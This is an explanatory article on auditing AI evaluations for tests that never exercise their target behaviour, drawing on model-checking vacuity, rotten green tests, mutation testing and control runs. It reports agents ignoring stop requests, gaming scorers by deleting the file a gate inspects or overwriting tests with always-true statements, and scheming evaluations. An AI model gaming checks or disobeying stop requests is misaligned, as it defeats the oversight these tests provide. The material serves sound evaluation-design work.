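# Auditing AI evaluations to find tests that never exercise their target behaviour

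## What it means for a test to exercise its target behaviour

In an AI evaluation, someone gives a model a task, lets it act, and scores the result by fixed rules. According to Kaur's *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026), every major AI laboratory now publishes safety evaluations before it deploys a new model, and regulators have begun to treat them as their main empirical basis for oversight decisions. Each score is valid only if the situation under test actually occurred, and the score alone does not show whether it did. If it did not, the software will usually return a score anyway, and on a safety test that score will usually look good. *The Illusion of Evaluation* (2026) describes the wider error of mistaking the existence of a result for sufficient evidence that a product is safe.

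In an invented example, testers give an agent (a language model that can call tools and change files) a folder of forty documents to reformat. Ninety seconds into the task, the test software sends it a message telling it to stop and leave the remaining documents alone. If the agent edits another document after that message, the run counts as disobedience. The testers do this a hundred times with each of two agents. The slow agent needs about four minutes, so the message always arrives while it is working, and it keeps editing in four of the hundred runs. The fast agent finishes in a minute, so the message is never sent and the test records no disobedience in a hundred runs. The fast agent looks more obedient in the results, but its runs never tested whether it would stop when told to.

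A test's target behaviour is the behaviour it is meant to measure, in this case obeying a request to stop. The trigger is the event that gives the model an opportunity to show that behaviour, in this case the message. The harness is the software that sets up the test, runs the model in it and keeps the records. The transcript is the log of one run, with the instructions, the model's messages, its tool calls and their outputs. The scorer, which can be a program, another model or a person, turns the transcript into a verdict. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* defines most of these terms in much the same way, but it calls the scorer a grader and distinguishes the evaluation harness from the agent harness, the software that lets a model act as an agent.

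### The links between the trigger and the verdict

For the score to be about obedience, six things must all hold, and the stop-request test can break at any of them.

1. The trigger occurs. The test breaks here when the agent finishes within ninety seconds and the harness never sends the message.
2. The trigger reaches the model. The harness sends the message, but the agent's software holds it in a queue until the task is over.
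3. The model engages with the task. The agent produces garbled text and never opens a document, so it has nothing to stop doing.
4. The model has a chance to show the behaviour. The message arrives just after the agent has saved the fortieth document, when obeying and disobeying look the same.
5. The harness records the conduct. The agent ignores the message and finishes the folder through a background script whose edits never enter the log.
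6. The scorer reads the right record. The scorer inspects a backup copy of the folder, which nobody touched, and finds no late edits.

A triggered run is one in which the trigger occurred, reached the model and left it a chance to act. A vacuous pass is a pass from a test that tested nothing relevant. *Doc2Harness* (Ge, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark in which models build agent software, uses "vacuous pass" for a test case that passes even though the feature under test never ran. One of its test cases has the software read a link that points outside its permitted folder, and checks that the outside file's contents do not appear. Software with a broken read function that cannot read any file would also satisfy this check.

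A model passes most tests for misconduct by not doing something, and most ways of breaking a test also keep the model from doing it. Tests of ability are somewhat safer, since a model normally has to produce something to pass them, but they can have the same flaw. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) examined τ-bench, which places agents in simulated customer service. Some of its airline tasks are deliberately impossible, such as changing a non-refundable ticket, and the agent should recognise this and decline. An agent that had no knowledge of ticketing rules and returned only empty responses passed 38% of the airline tasks and outranked one built on GPT-4o.

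The distinctions between occurrence, delivery and opportunity matter when an agent works in software that changes around it. In *EnvOS*, Kadu, Gopal and colleagues (2026) study agents that have read a value, such as the location of a clinic appointment, which then changes before they act on it. If an agent books the wrong location, the agent may be at fault. But the change may never have fired, it may have fired before the agent saw the old value (so that nothing the agent knew became out of date), the update may never have arrived, or the scorer may have erred. Kadu and colleagues therefore log when the application serves a page separately from when the model receives it, and they take neither event as evidence that the model understood the page. They also decide whether a run was valid before they score it, so that faults in the test machinery are not counted as agent failures.

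Opportunity is harder to guarantee than delivery, because the agent partly decides what it sees and when. *SSCBench* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) feeds agents false tool results, such as an airline system reporting a successful change when the reservation has not changed. It counts a run as "triggered" if the fault took effect and reached the agent, which is slightly looser than the definition above. This is enough to show that an error spread, but showing that an agent relied on the error *despite contrary evidence* also requires that the evidence was in view before the agent first used the false information. An agent that looks up the reservation and then tells the customer that the flight has changed meets this condition. An agent that tells the customer first and looks afterwards does not, even though it makes the same false statement. Of 44 runs in which the agent acted on the fault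 and contrary evidence appeared at some point, the evidence appeared in time in only 17.

A test can also fail to exercise its target behaviour because the model never reaches the situation being tested. Munirathinam (2026), in *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?*, ran a real counterpart of the stop-request test and a related experiment in which a server asks agents to withdraw as they log in. One model, Llama-3.3-70B, registered the login notice in only 3 of 20 trials. In the other 17, it produced degenerate output and never connected. Munirathinam left the model out of the pooled rate, which seems right. A scorer that counted explicit withdrawals would have marked those 17 trials as defiance, while one that counted commands issued after the notice would have marked them as perfect obedience. Both would have been wrong, because the model was not responding to the notice.

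Test designers can secure some of the links in advance. Munirathinam tested the request to stop midway on a task with several steps, so that work always remained when the request arrived. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) cuts a recorded session at a chosen point, inserts the stop request and asks the model for its next response, so the agent cannot finish before the request arrives. Replies that contain neither a stop nor any work on the task are classed as "no decision" rather than obedience. Using a recorded session is probably worth it for a question about stopping, although it makes the test somewhat less realistic: the history may come from a different agent, and in the benchmark part of the study the harness does not execute the model's task commands.

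### What zero observed failures can mean

An agent can have zero failures either because it is obedient and stops whenever someone asks, or because the test is idle and no agent, however disobedient, could have failed it. A reader cannot tell which of these happened from the failure count alone.

Kaur argues that a clean result is evidence of safety only to the extent that an unsafe model would have been less likely to produce it. If a procedure draws out failures equally often from safe and unsafe models, such as an attack that succeeds nine times in ten against either, its clean results are no evidence of safety. The same is true of an idle test, which draws out failures from neither. Running it more often does not help, because a hundred thousand runs in which no stop request is sent provide no more evidence than one.

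A clean result can still be strong evidence. Kaur calculates that if the harm rate is about one per cent, 520 prompts without a harmful output carry 1.4 times as much evidence as a single harmful output would. Against a rate of one in a thousand, the same clean result barely shifts the odds. These figures apply only if each prompt could have drawn out the harm. A result of zero harmful outputs may therefore mislead because there were too few runs or because the runs tested nothing, and running more prompts fixes only the first problem.

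*Four Ways to Forge a Bundle My Own Verifier Calls Clean* (2026) reduces the second problem to two questions about any automated check. The first is whether the check can pass without executing, for example because a file is missing or a search pattern matches nothing. The second is whether anyone has shown, in this run and on this machine, that its detector can fire. The paper does not count a check as observed to work until someone has seen it fail.

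Engineers already suspect the test when a model does badly. Anthropic advises that when a frontier model passes none of many trials at a task, the most likely explanation is a broken task, not an incapable agent. A misconduct test with no failures in many trials deserves the same suspicion, but probably gets it less often because everyone was hoping for that result.

### Failures in situations the model never met

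The fault can also lower a model's score. Suppose the harness schedules the stop message at the start of each run, to be sent ninety seconds later, but logs it as already sent. A scorer that relies on the log will count every edit as made after the request. The fast agent behaves as before and still receives no message, but its score drops from perfect to the worst possible because all hundred runs are now marked disobedient.

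Something close to this happened in a project on scheming, the covert pursuit of goals that conflict with those of a model's developers. As its researchers recount in *scheming evals mislead in both directions*, a post on the forum LessWrong, the harness created an empty output file before each run of certain scenarios. The scorer read that file on the model's first turn, when the model had only looked around, found the required items missing and logged a covert violation. Of 712 affected runs, 676 were false positives, and the strongest signal in the whole project fell to zero after the correction. (The same project also had a scorer that missed responses which the model made openly.)

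Many recorded failures can turn out to be no evidence that a model failed at the target behaviour. *Beyond Type-checking* (2026) studied machine-written formal specifications, which are precise statements of what a program must do, and re-examined 469 results that an earlier evaluator had recorded as not passing. Of these, 357 were explicit harness errors, and the other 112 lacked the evidence needed to show that the specification's meaning was wrong. The records therefore could not confirm that any of the 469 results was a model's mistake.

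Cases are harder to classify when the agent's own choices kept the situation from arising. *AgentAbstain* (2026) tests whether agents hold back when they should, and for 1,637 runs it identifies when, if ever, the reason to hold back became visible. In 8.6% of the runs the reason never became visible, and in another 1.2% the agent acted before it could have seen the reason. Together those runs make up about a quarter of the recorded failures. The agent did fall short in many of them, since it could have looked further, but *AgentAbstain* attributes the runs in which the reason never became visible to poor exploration, not poor judgment. *Trust and Task Completion in the World of Consumer AI Agents* (2026) handles a similar case more cautiously. In some of its email tasks, the hazard appears only after the agent has written to someone. If the agent never writes, the task counts as incomplete,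 but the agent's trustworthiness stays unmeasured "because the hazard never arrived". This rule is better for claims about judgment because it counts the unfinished task against the agent without scoring a decision the agent never faced.

### Three faults that resemble this one

A test can present a situation that the model responds to, but elicit a different behaviour from the one it is named after. This risk is greatest when researchers define their terms loosely, a problem that *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) criticises in work on scheming and that a review of 445 evaluations, described in Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?*, found across many fields. If a test's answers have leaked into the model's training data, the model can pass from memory. A model can also game the scorer by earning credit in a way the designers did not intend to reward, which is the main concern of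 *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (Shao, Chen and colleagues, 2026).

A model can pass a test vacuously without strategic behaviour or prior knowledge. Shao and colleagues observe that an invalid scoring path can yield a misleading score even when the model does nothing strategic. Searching transcripts for signs of cheating will therefore not find a test that never exercises its target behaviour. The fast agent's transcripts, for example, show a competent agent reformatting forty documents as instructed.

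### Absolute and relative claims

How much harm a faulty test does depends on what people want to conclude from it. An absolute claim is about the size of a score, such as "the slow agent ignores 4% of stop requests." A relative claim is about order, such as "the slow agent ignores more stop requests than the fast one." In the invented example, both kinds of claim fail for the fast agent because it received no stop requests. Its 0% therefore doesn't measure how often it ignores them, and can't be meaningfully compared with the slow agent's score, which is based on a hundred requests.

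If the harness had lost the same share of requests to both agents, both percentages would be wrong, but the agents' order might well still be right. An audit should check whether the loss is equal, because agents differ in how often they reach the trigger. In *AgentAbstain*, some models failed to reach it in at most 3.1% of runs, and others in 8 to 20%.

Even when a test exercises its target behaviour, its result may not hold in other settings. Biyani and colleagues found that Qwen 3.8 27B failed to comply with 11.7% of stop requests on Terminal-Bench 2, a set of command-line tasks, compared with 8.5% for DeepSeek V4 Pro. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repairs, Qwen failed to comply with 0.9% and DeepSeek with 3.6%. The requests reached both models in both settings, but Qwen was the less compliant model only on Terminal-Bench 2.

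Some conclusions don't depend on size or order. *The Illusion of Evaluation* points out that a failure in an adversarial test can be consequential without providing an estimate of how common such failures are. One transcript in which the slow agent receives the message, acknowledges it and then edits five more documents establishes that the agent can disobey a stop request, even if the 4% figure is wrong.

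## How software and hardware testing detect checks that never run

Engineers ran into the fast agent's problem long before anyone evaluated language models. Hardware designers described it in the 1990s, when they began using computers to prove their designs correct, and programmers later found it in ordinary software tests. Most of what they learned also applies to AI evaluations, although language models are harder to analyse than circuits.

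### Formulas that hold for the wrong reason

In model checking, an engineer supplies a model of a design and writes a requirement as a logical formula. A program called a model checker works out whether the formula is true in every possible run of the model. If some run violates the formula, the model checker returns that run as a counterexample. Otherwise, most tools report only that the formula is true, so the engineer has little to inspect.

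The usual example is the requirement that every request is eventually acknowledged. Suppose an engineer sets up the model so that no component ever issues a request. The requirement says "if a request occurs, an acknowledgement follows", and a statement of that form is true whenever its first half is false. The model checker therefore reports success, and would do so even if the design had no acknowledgement circuit. Engineers call this antecedent failure, and it also explains the fast agent's perfect record.

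In the notation of temporal logic, the requirement is

G(request → F ack)

where G means "at every moment", → means "if … then", and F means "now or at some later moment". Ilan Beer and colleagues, who worked from hardware verification at IBM, gave a general definition of what is wrong with it in a system without requests. As Jeon (2026), in *Silent Success*, summarises the definition, a part of a formula affects the formula in a given model if some replacement for that part would change whether the formula is true there. A true formula is vacuous in the model if at least one of its parts does not affect it, so that anything at all could stand in that part's place. The same formula can be vacuous in one model and not in another.

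Trying every possible replacement would take forever, but for a formula like this one a single replacement is enough. Acknowledgements can only help to make the formula true, so the hardest thing to put in their place is something that never happens. Replacing "ack" with "false" gives

G(request → F false)

Since "false" never becomes true, this formula can hold only if no request ever occurs. The engineer runs the model checker again, this time on the new formula. If it holds, the model contains no requests, and the original formula was true regardless of how the design handles acknowledgements.

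Each request, by contrast, makes the formula harder to satisfy, so the hardest replacement for "request" is "true". This gives G(F ack), which means that at every moment an acknowledgement is still to come. If that holds, the design may be sending acknowledgements on a timer without ever reading its request line. The original formula is vacuous here too, even though both requests and acknowledgements occur. The equivalent in the stop-request test would be an agent with a built-in time limit of ninety seconds. The message arrives while plenty of documents remain, and the agent passes because it edits none of them, but it would have stopped anyway, which only a run without the message would show.

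If the formula with "false" in it fails, the model checker returns a counterexample, which is more useful than a plain success. The counterexample has to be a run containing a request, and since the original formula is true in every run, an acknowledgement must follow that request. Beer and colleagues called a run in which the formula holds non-trivially an "interesting witness". The engineer can read it to check whether the request and the acknowledgement look as intended. Testers of an AI agent can likewise look for one transcript in which the stop message arrives midway and the agent stops because of it. If they can't produce one from a hundred passing runs, they should find out why before reporting the score.

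Vacuous formulas seem to have been common when engineers first looked for them. *Four Ways to Forge a Bundle My Own Verifier Calls Clean* quotes a report by Beer and colleagues that typically 20% of formulas were trivially valid in first verification runs. They added that trivial validity always pointed to a real problem in the design, the specification or the model of the environment. The 20% figure is a rule of thumb from one company's hardware projects, before anyone had cleaned up the formulas, so it is no basis for expecting the same share in AI evaluations. It does show that specialists with formal tools regularly wrote vacuous formulas and did not notice by reading them.

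Later experience was more mixed. *Vacuity in practice*, by Ben-David, Copty and colleagues, cites other studies as showing that engineers do not regard every vacuity found in practice as a problem. Some definitions also require so much computation that an engineer may wait a long time for results of no interest. This is probably partly because the definitions had widened. The original method covered a restricted set of formulas, and later researchers examined more kinds of formula in finer detail. *Vacuum Cleaning CTL Formulae*, by Purandare and Somenzi, describes the search as one for properties that hold and could be made stronger without failing. By that standard, a requirement to acknowledge within ten clock cycles is suspect if the design always answers within three, though few engineers would call this a fault. A vacuity warning is therefore a reason to look at the test, but someone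 still has to decide whether the part of the requirement that had no effect on the result matters.

The idea also applies to tests that cover a finite number of cases. Jeon describes work by Ball and Kupferman, who count a set of tests as passing vacuously if it would also pass under some stronger specification. In one of their examples, the tests take the system through all of its transitions but leave one element of the specification unexercised.

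### Tests whose assertions never execute

Most software never goes through a model checker. Programmers instead write unit tests, which are short programs that set up a situation, run a piece of code and check the result with assertions, or statements that something must be true. A test fails if it hits an error or executes a false assertion. Otherwise, the test framework usually reports that it passed. A test can therefore pass even if some of its assertions never execute.

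*Rotten Green Tests* (Delplanque, Ducasse and colleagues, 2018) gave the name "rotten green test" to a test that passes and contains assertions but does not execute them. One of its examples, from the programming language Pharo, was meant to check that a collection can write out its elements separated by commas. The test wrote the elements to a stream, then was supposed to split the resulting text into pieces and compare each piece with the original element in a loop. But the programmer had taken the text from a variable that was always empty, so the loop had nothing to go through, and the test's only assertion, which was inside the loop, never ran.

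Someone reported this as a bug in February 2013, but the test was passing, and the maintainers closed the report without doing anything. The test was still in Pharo at the end of 2017. Delplanque and colleagues consider a test like this worse than no test because of its effect on coverage, the measure of how much of a program runs during testing. The test makes the method count as exercised, when a coverage report might otherwise have shown that nobody was testing it.

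#### How DrTest finds them

Delplanque and colleagues built a tool, DrTest, that combines static analysis, which reads the code without running it, with dynamic analysis, which observes the code as it runs. DrTest has to run the code because reading it doesn't always show whether an assertion inside a loop or a condition will execute. It also has to read the code because observation alone cannot distinguish a rotten test from a smoke test, which contains no assertions by design and only checks that the code doesn't crash.

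DrTest starts with a list of the framework's basic assertion methods. It then looks for helper methods, which programmers often write to hold assertions they use repeatedly. A helper is any non-test method in the test class or its ancestors that calls a basic assertion or another helper, so DrTest repeats the search until it finds no more. Next, it wraps every assertion and helper in code that records the call and then passes it on. It runs the tests one at a time, clearing the records before each.

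For each passing test, DrTest compares the notes with the code. It labels a test that contains assertions good if some of them ran and rotten if none did. If neither the test nor its helpers contain any assertions, it is a smoke test. DrTest also flags helpers that run without reaching an assertion, and it reports which test exposed the problem, because a helper can work in one test and be rotten in another.

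DrTest flagged 34 of the 14,539 tests in eight parts of the Pharo system, with at least one in seven of the eight parts. At least nineteen were plainly accidents. Four misused streams in the way just described. Ten were compiler tests that began with a reversed condition. According to the comment above it, the test should not run if the source code was unavailable, but the condition skipped the test whenever the source code was available.

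The other five tested a feature of Pharo that rewrites certain instructions while a program runs. A bug in that feature inserted an early exit into the test methods that were supposed to catch it, so each test ended before it reached its assertion. The tests' source code looked correct, so nobody could have found the fault by reading it. An agent can also disable part of an evaluation by accident, for example by crashing the process that would have recorded its next action.

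Many of the remaining flags were false alarms, and one kind is relevant to tests of misconduct. Some programmers had written a call that should produce an error, followed by an assertion that always fails. If the code works, the error occurs first and the assertion never runs. Similarly, in a scorer that looks for disobedience, the line that records a violation should not run when the agent behaves well. The fact that this line did not run is therefore not evidence of whether the scorer works. An auditor needs to know whether the scorer reached the condition before that line, evaluated it on real data, and found it false.

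#### How common they are

The first version of DrTest also missed some rotten tests. It counted a test as good if any assertion ran, so a programmer could have hidden the empty loop by adding one trivial assertion at the top. *Rotten Green Tests* (Delplanque, Ducasse and colleagues, 2019) describes a later version that tracks each place in the code from which a test calls an assertion. This version found 294 rotten tests among 19,905 in mature Pharo projects, or about 1.5%, compared with 0.2% in the earlier sample. The finer tracking probably accounts for some of the increase, but the samples also differed. The researchers report no missed cases for the later version, though it still raises some false alarms.

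A study of about a hundred mature projects in each of Java, Pharo and Python found rotten green tests in all three languages, and they fell into similar categories. Some of those in Pharo and Python hid bugs in the code. All three languages also had missed skips, a related fault in which a test that doesn't apply in the current setting just returns, and the framework counts it as passed instead of skipped.

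For C++, *Rotten Green Tests in Google Test* (2023) describes a version of the Google Test framework that detects rotten assertions itself, without changes to the tests. It found 183 in the unit tests of LLVM, a large compiler project, and one in Google Test's own test suite. These figures count assertions rather than tests, so they can't be compared with the Pharo percentages. The new version can raise false alarms when a test runs with several settings and some assertions apply only to certain ones, and it does not yet detect rotten assertions in helper methods. An AI evaluation harness could build in a similar check by recording, for every run, whether the scorer reached the comparison that decides the verdict.

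### Assertions that run without testing the result

A test can execute its assertions without checking what the code computes. It might run a complicated calculation and then assert only that the program has a version number. *Four Ways to Forge a Bundle* and Jeon both recount an example from Schuler and Zeller, in which tests ran 83% of the statements in a parser, a program that breaks text into its components, but never checked any of the parsed results. Schuler and Zeller proposed a stricter measure, checked coverage, which counts a statement only if its result affects a value that an assertion checks, and the parser's coverage by that measure was zero.

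Mutation testing addresses the same question by experiment. A tool makes a small change to the program, such as turning "less than" into "less than or equal to" or deleting a statement, and runs the tests on the changed version, called a mutant. If any test fails, the tests have detected the change. If they all pass, the mutant has survived, and no test result depends on the change. The share of mutants detected is the mutation score. In the parser example, a mutant that returned the wrong words without crashing would survive, even though the tests run the faulty line every time.

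Replacing "ack" with "false" in a formula is much like mutation testing, except that the engineer changes the requirement, whereas mutation testing usually changes the program. In a survey that *Four Ways to Forge a Bundle* cites, Kupferman argues that vacuity and coverage checks in model checking are essentially the same because both repeat the verification on an altered input. In each case, if a change that should affect the result does not, the check was not testing the part that changed.

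#### Mutating a checker

The technique can also be applied to programs that check others, so it is directly relevant to scorers. *Four Ways to Forge a Bundle* applies it to a verifier that decides whether the evidence behind a set of published results is in order. An outside engineer had fooled the verifier with a bundle that claimed 9,999 verdicts when the evidence held three. He had replaced one evidence file with the single word "null". The verifier tried to recompute the claims from an empty file, found no mismatch and accepted the bundle.

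After repairing this fault, the verifier's developer deleted the statements that refuse a bundle, one at a time, and reran all the tests after each deletion. For 75 of the 112 statements, no test failed. A set of sixteen tampered bundles, made to prove that the verifier could refuse, detected only ten of the deletions and could have detected at most sixteen.

The developer then tried two remedies. He first fixed four more forgeries and tested those fixes. The fixes added new refusal statements, and the tests now detected 39 of 119 deletions, but still only 37 of the original 112. He then wrote a test for each untested refusal, which raised the total to 112 of 119. Some of that gain follows from the method, since the new tests targeted the statements that the score counts, and he measured only his own system. The first result suggests that when a laboratory fixes a bug in an evaluation, even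 a good fix may leave every other check as untested as before.

#### What a good mutation score can hide

Schuler and Zeller warned that a program can get a high mutation score without any real checks, because many mutants crash and a crash fails the test. Other mutants change a program's text without changing what it does, so no test could detect them, and someone has to decide which surviving mutants are of this kind. During the work on the verifier, the measuring tools themselves reported success seven times while measuring nothing, once with a perfect score.

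A score also loses meaning once people have used the same mutants to improve the checks. In *Bounded Loops*, Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) tested gates, the automatic checks that decide whether an agent has finished a piece of work, by deliberately damaging finished work. After they repaired the gates, the gates accepted none of 209 damaged versions. They then damaged the work in new ways, and the unchanged gates accepted 23.3% of it. Bhardwaj and colleagues conclude that the zero meant the set of mutants was exhausted, not that the gates were good. Anyone who tests a scorer this way should hold back some kinds of damage until the scorer is finished.

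Testers can apply the logic of mutation testing to an AI evaluation by introducing a fault that the evaluation is meant to detect and seeing whether the score changes. They cannot delete one line of a language model to make it ignore stop requests and leave it otherwise the same, but they can substitute an agent that they know to be disobedient, which is a positive control, or corrupt the records that they give to the scorer.

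### Verdicts for checks that did not run

Even when each check works, the rule that combines their results can count missing results as a pass. Jeon describes a case from a release gate, a set of automatic checks that a new version of software must pass before release.

The gate protected a system that searches stored sensor readings for certain conditions. In this run, nobody had initialised one of the databases that the checks read. Every check that needed the database raised an error, and the gate marked those checks as unavailable. They included both of the checks for false alarms. The gate ran 6 of its 8 consistency checks. It reported a pass after 48 seconds, and builds kept passing in this state for roughly two weeks. The short run time was the only outward sign of trouble, and it would have looked like an improvement to anyone watching.

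Two rules decided the result. The first passed if there were no failures among the checks that had produced a result, so it passed when there were no results at all. The second combined the available results into a single answer and passed unless that answer was "false". When nothing had run, the answer was a placeholder meaning "no answer", so this rule passed too. In both cases, the checks that had failed to run were no longer on the list when the rule was applied. Each component behaved as programmed, including an earlier step that detected the database error and reduced it to a warning.

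#### The expected count and the third verdict

After the repair, the gate compares the number of checks evaluated with the number expected. It derives the expected number from the check definitions, so adding a check raises it automatically. The repair also added a third verdict alongside pass and violation, "unable to determine", which blocks the release. The next build failed on the same 6 of 8 checks that had been passing for two weeks. The gate passed again only after the team had fixed the missing pieces and the counts stood at 8 of 8 and 7 of 7. Six of the eleven tests written for the new rule failed against the old code, each because the old code passed a run in which nothing had been evaluated. Jeon recommends testing every such gate with an input in which no check can run, which takes little effort but which people rarely think of.

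For the stop-request test, the expected number is the 100 messages the testers planned to send, and the evaluated number is how many reached an agent while it still had documents to edit. The fast agent's evaluated number would have been 0 out of 100, so nobody would have reported its obedience as perfect.

The expected number must not come from a list that is already missing cases. Jeon made this mistake in another tool, a script that searched changed files for confidential terms. The script dropped deleted files before counting, so when four files had changed, it reported that it had examined three of three. The same mistake in an AI evaluation would be to use the number of runs that produced a complete transcript as the number of runs planned.

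Matching counts show only that the checks ran, so the repaired gate still passed if a detector ran but missed its target. Separate work on the same system later found a detector that fired by a margin of 0.000177 percentage points, and the gate would still have passed if that detector had stopped firing. Finding such a weakness requires something closer to mutation testing, in which someone changes the data and checks whether the detector responds.

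This case rests only on Jeon's account of an anonymised system. Outsiders can't inspect the gate, and Jeon did not establish whether its other rules had the same flaw. Readers can easily verify the mechanism without trusting the account, because any rule that passes when it counts zero violations will pass an empty list. The case provides no estimate of how often this happens in practice.

Jeon also suggests labelling a zero before anyone uses it as evidence. A count of zero refusals can be "unviolated", if the check was evaluated and found nothing wrong, "unreachable", if no input could trigger the check, or "unexecuted", if the check was never evaluated. Only an unviolated zero counts in an agent's favour. In the stop-request test, the fast agent's zero is unexecuted. A scorer that inspects an untouched backup copy of the folder produces an unreachable zero, since no edit the agent makes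 could change the result.

#### Gates that accept missing work

The release gate's data was missing because of an accident in its environment, but the agent under test can also cause a check's input to be missing. Bhardwaj and colleagues define a vacuous gate as a check that is satisfied by the absence of the thing it checks. For instance, a gate that looks for errors in a report will find none if there is no report. An agent can get past such a gate in one attempt by deleting the file the gate inspects. One way to test for this is to remove the file and see whether the gate still passes.

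Bhardwaj and colleagues found 47 vacuous gates in their own catalogue of agent tasks, in code that had already passed review and shipped. They say the number describes their gates, not agent software in general. One gate was supposed to catch invented legal citations, but it built its search pattern from the same list of references it used to validate citations. When an agent made up a case in a law reporter that wasn't on the list, the gate read the file, but the pattern didn't match the citation, so the gate never checked it.

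How to treat a verdict of "unable to determine" depends on its purpose. A release gate can reasonably treat it as a failure, because a mistaken block only delays the release. But if an evaluation that measures how often a model misbehaves counted every undetermined run as misconduct, it would report violations that never happened, as the scorer in the scheming project did. Such an evaluation should report the number of undetermined runs separately, alongside the passes and failures.

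Sometimes missing material is itself a failure by the agent. Bhardwaj and colleagues decide this by who owns the file, and the harness declares before the run which files the agent may not change. A missing or unreadable file means that the work is at fault if the file belongs to the agent, and that the checker is broken if the agent was not allowed to change it, even though the two files may look exactly alike. Under this rule, an agent that leaves no output folder has failed its task, while a missing stop message is the harness's fault. The rule is less helpful when the agent never looked up available information, as in some of the *AgentAbstain* runs.

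## Control runs with known outcomes

Before evaluating any model, testers can catch many of these faults by running the test on a subject whose correct result they already know. Laboratory scientists call this a control. A working test must report the effect in a positive control, where it is known to be present, and must not report it in a negative control, where it is known to be absent. If a control gives the wrong result, the fault is in the test, because the correct result was already known.

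What counts as the effect depends on the test. In a test of ability, the effect is success, so a correct solution is a positive control and an agent that does nothing is a negative one. In the stop-request test, the effect is disobedience, so the positive control is an agent that ignores the message.

### An agent that does nothing

The easiest control to run is an agent that ends every run at once or returns empty replies. It should score zero on a test of ability. If it scores more, the points are coming from something other than the ability.

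The Agentic Benchmark Checklist, which Zhu and colleagues published in July 2025, separates two requirements. A test has task validity if an agent can succeed at the task if and only if it has the ability being tested. It has outcome validity if the scorer reports success if and only if the agent succeeded. The stop-request test lacks task validity if the message never arrives, and it lacks outcome validity if the scorer checks the wrong copy of the folder.

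An agent that does nothing passed 38% of τ-bench's airline tasks, while the agent built on GPT-4o passed 35%. The do-nothing agent also passed 6% of the retail tasks. Its pass rates exactly match the shares of tasks that the designers had made impossible. On those tasks, the scorer mainly checks that the database has not changed, which is true whether the agent declines the request or says nothing. A second trivial agent, which replied with the entire database, passed 40% of the airline tasks and 9.6% of the retail tasks. It gained the extra points on tasks where the scorer only checked whether the reply contained a piece of database text.

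Task validity and outcome validity are harder to separate here than their definitions suggest. Zhu and colleagues introduce the case as a failure of task validity, but in their detailed assessment τ-bench passes every task-validity check and fails several outcome-validity checks. The label matters less than the fix, which is to require some evidence that the agent looked up the ticket and refused for the right reason.

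It is better to report results on the impossible tasks separately than to subtract 38 points from every agent's score. A real agent may fail some of these tasks, for instance by changing a ticket it should have left alone, so its total score doesn't show how many points it earned on them. Repeating the runs doesn't remove these points either. The do-nothing agent does the same thing each time, so it still scores 38% when an agent has to succeed on every one of several attempts, while a less consistent agent's score falls.

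A do-nothing agent should record no violations on a test of misconduct. Running it as a control is still useful because it shows how the harness labels an inactive run. If the label is "obedient", the harness cannot distinguish obedience from inactivity. A related control lets the agent act but removes its input, for example by having a driving policy steer without any view of the road.

### A reference solution that should pass

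A reference solution is a known correct answer that a program can replay through the whole harness. If it fails, either nobody can complete the task in that environment or the scorer rejects correct work. If it passes, the task can be completed and the scorer accepts that solution, though it may still reject a different correct answer.

OSWorld, a benchmark in which agents operate a computer, had no automatic solver that could be rerun to check that its tasks still worked. Human experts had confirmed that the tasks could be solved, but some depended on live websites that later changed. Zhu and colleagues found that 13 of the 46 tasks in the Chrome browser section no longer worked, which lowered one leading agent's score there by 28 percentage points. Evaluators therefore need to replay a reference solution before each round of testing, because websites may have changed since it last passed.

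A task that agents pass too easily can also reveal a flaw in the test. In trial runs of CVE-Bench, which tests whether agents can exploit weaknesses in web applications, Zhu and colleagues noticed that agents always passed one kind of task. The scorer counted any contact with a certain server as proof that the agent had made the application contact it, but agents could contact the server directly. After the testers closed that route, success rates fell by 10%.

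A reference solution cannot detect the fault that the do-nothing agent exposed. τ-bench's reference solutions passed because its scorer accepted correct work, but the scorer also accepted empty responses. Zhu and colleagues assessed ten benchmarks in detail and credited six with something that can serve as an automatic solver, but only one, GAIA, with results for a trivial agent. Benchmark designers seem to check much more often that correct work passes than that a missing answer fails.

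### How many benchmarks had faults, and whether anyone repaired them

Seven of the ten benchmarks had faults in task validity, seven had faults in outcome validity, and all ten had faults in how they reported results. These were popular open-source benchmarks that major AI companies used or that had won academic awards, but they were not a random sample. The checklist also counts small faults along with large ones. In WebArena, a set of web-browsing tasks, a do-nothing agent passed 4.4% of tasks, a much smaller problem than τ-bench's.

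Zhu and colleagues repaired only one benchmark, CVE-Bench, which is not among the ten. The repair removed an overestimate of about 33 percentage points, nearly all of it caused by a check that looked for a particular command in a database log without confirming that the command had run.

The assessment of the ten benchmarks documents faults but no later repairs. Zhu and colleagues warn that it describes each benchmark as it stood at the time and that revised versions may give different results. The 38% figure therefore applies to one version of τ-bench and may or may not hold for later ones. Anyone who relies on a current τ-bench score can check by running the do-nothing agent on the version that produced the score.

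### An agent with the fault the test should expose

For a test of misconduct, the most valuable control is usually a scripted agent that misbehaves in exactly the way the test is meant to detect. In the stop-request test, this is a short program that reformats all forty documents and ignores every message. The test should mark it disobedient in all of a hundred runs. If the test marks it obedient every time, the test is idle, and the testers have learned this without paying to run a model. Kadu and colleagues use scripted checks in EnvOS for a similar purpose.

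If a script that always ignores the message to stop is marked disobedient in only sixty of a hundred runs, testers can examine the other forty to find out why. The message may have arrived late, or the log may have missed some edits. Testers can also use a script to check whether the test measures the rate of disobedience correctly. A script that ignores the message in four runs out of a hundred and stops in the rest should score 4%. If it scores 2%, the test is missing half of the disobedience.

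The scripted fault should not be too easy to detect. Lin, Ren and colleagues (2026) present *ARE-bench*, a benchmark that gives agents a step in a real research project and uses a model to judge their work. Before releasing a task, they test the judge on prepared submissions. An empty submission should score near zero, and a fabricated one, which looks complete but has false content, should score clearly below the work of real agents. Almost any judge will reject an empty folder, so that control mainly shows that the judge reads the folder. The fabricated submission shows whether the judge checks the content or only notices that the expected files and headings are there.

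Sometimes the control agent has to tamper with the tests. SWE-Lancer, a set of paid programming jobs, kept its tests in a password-protected archive, but an agent could overwrite files in the archive without the password. Zhu and colleagues report that an agent can score 100% without doing any of the jobs by replacing the tests with a statement that is always true.

### A harmless case that should not be flagged

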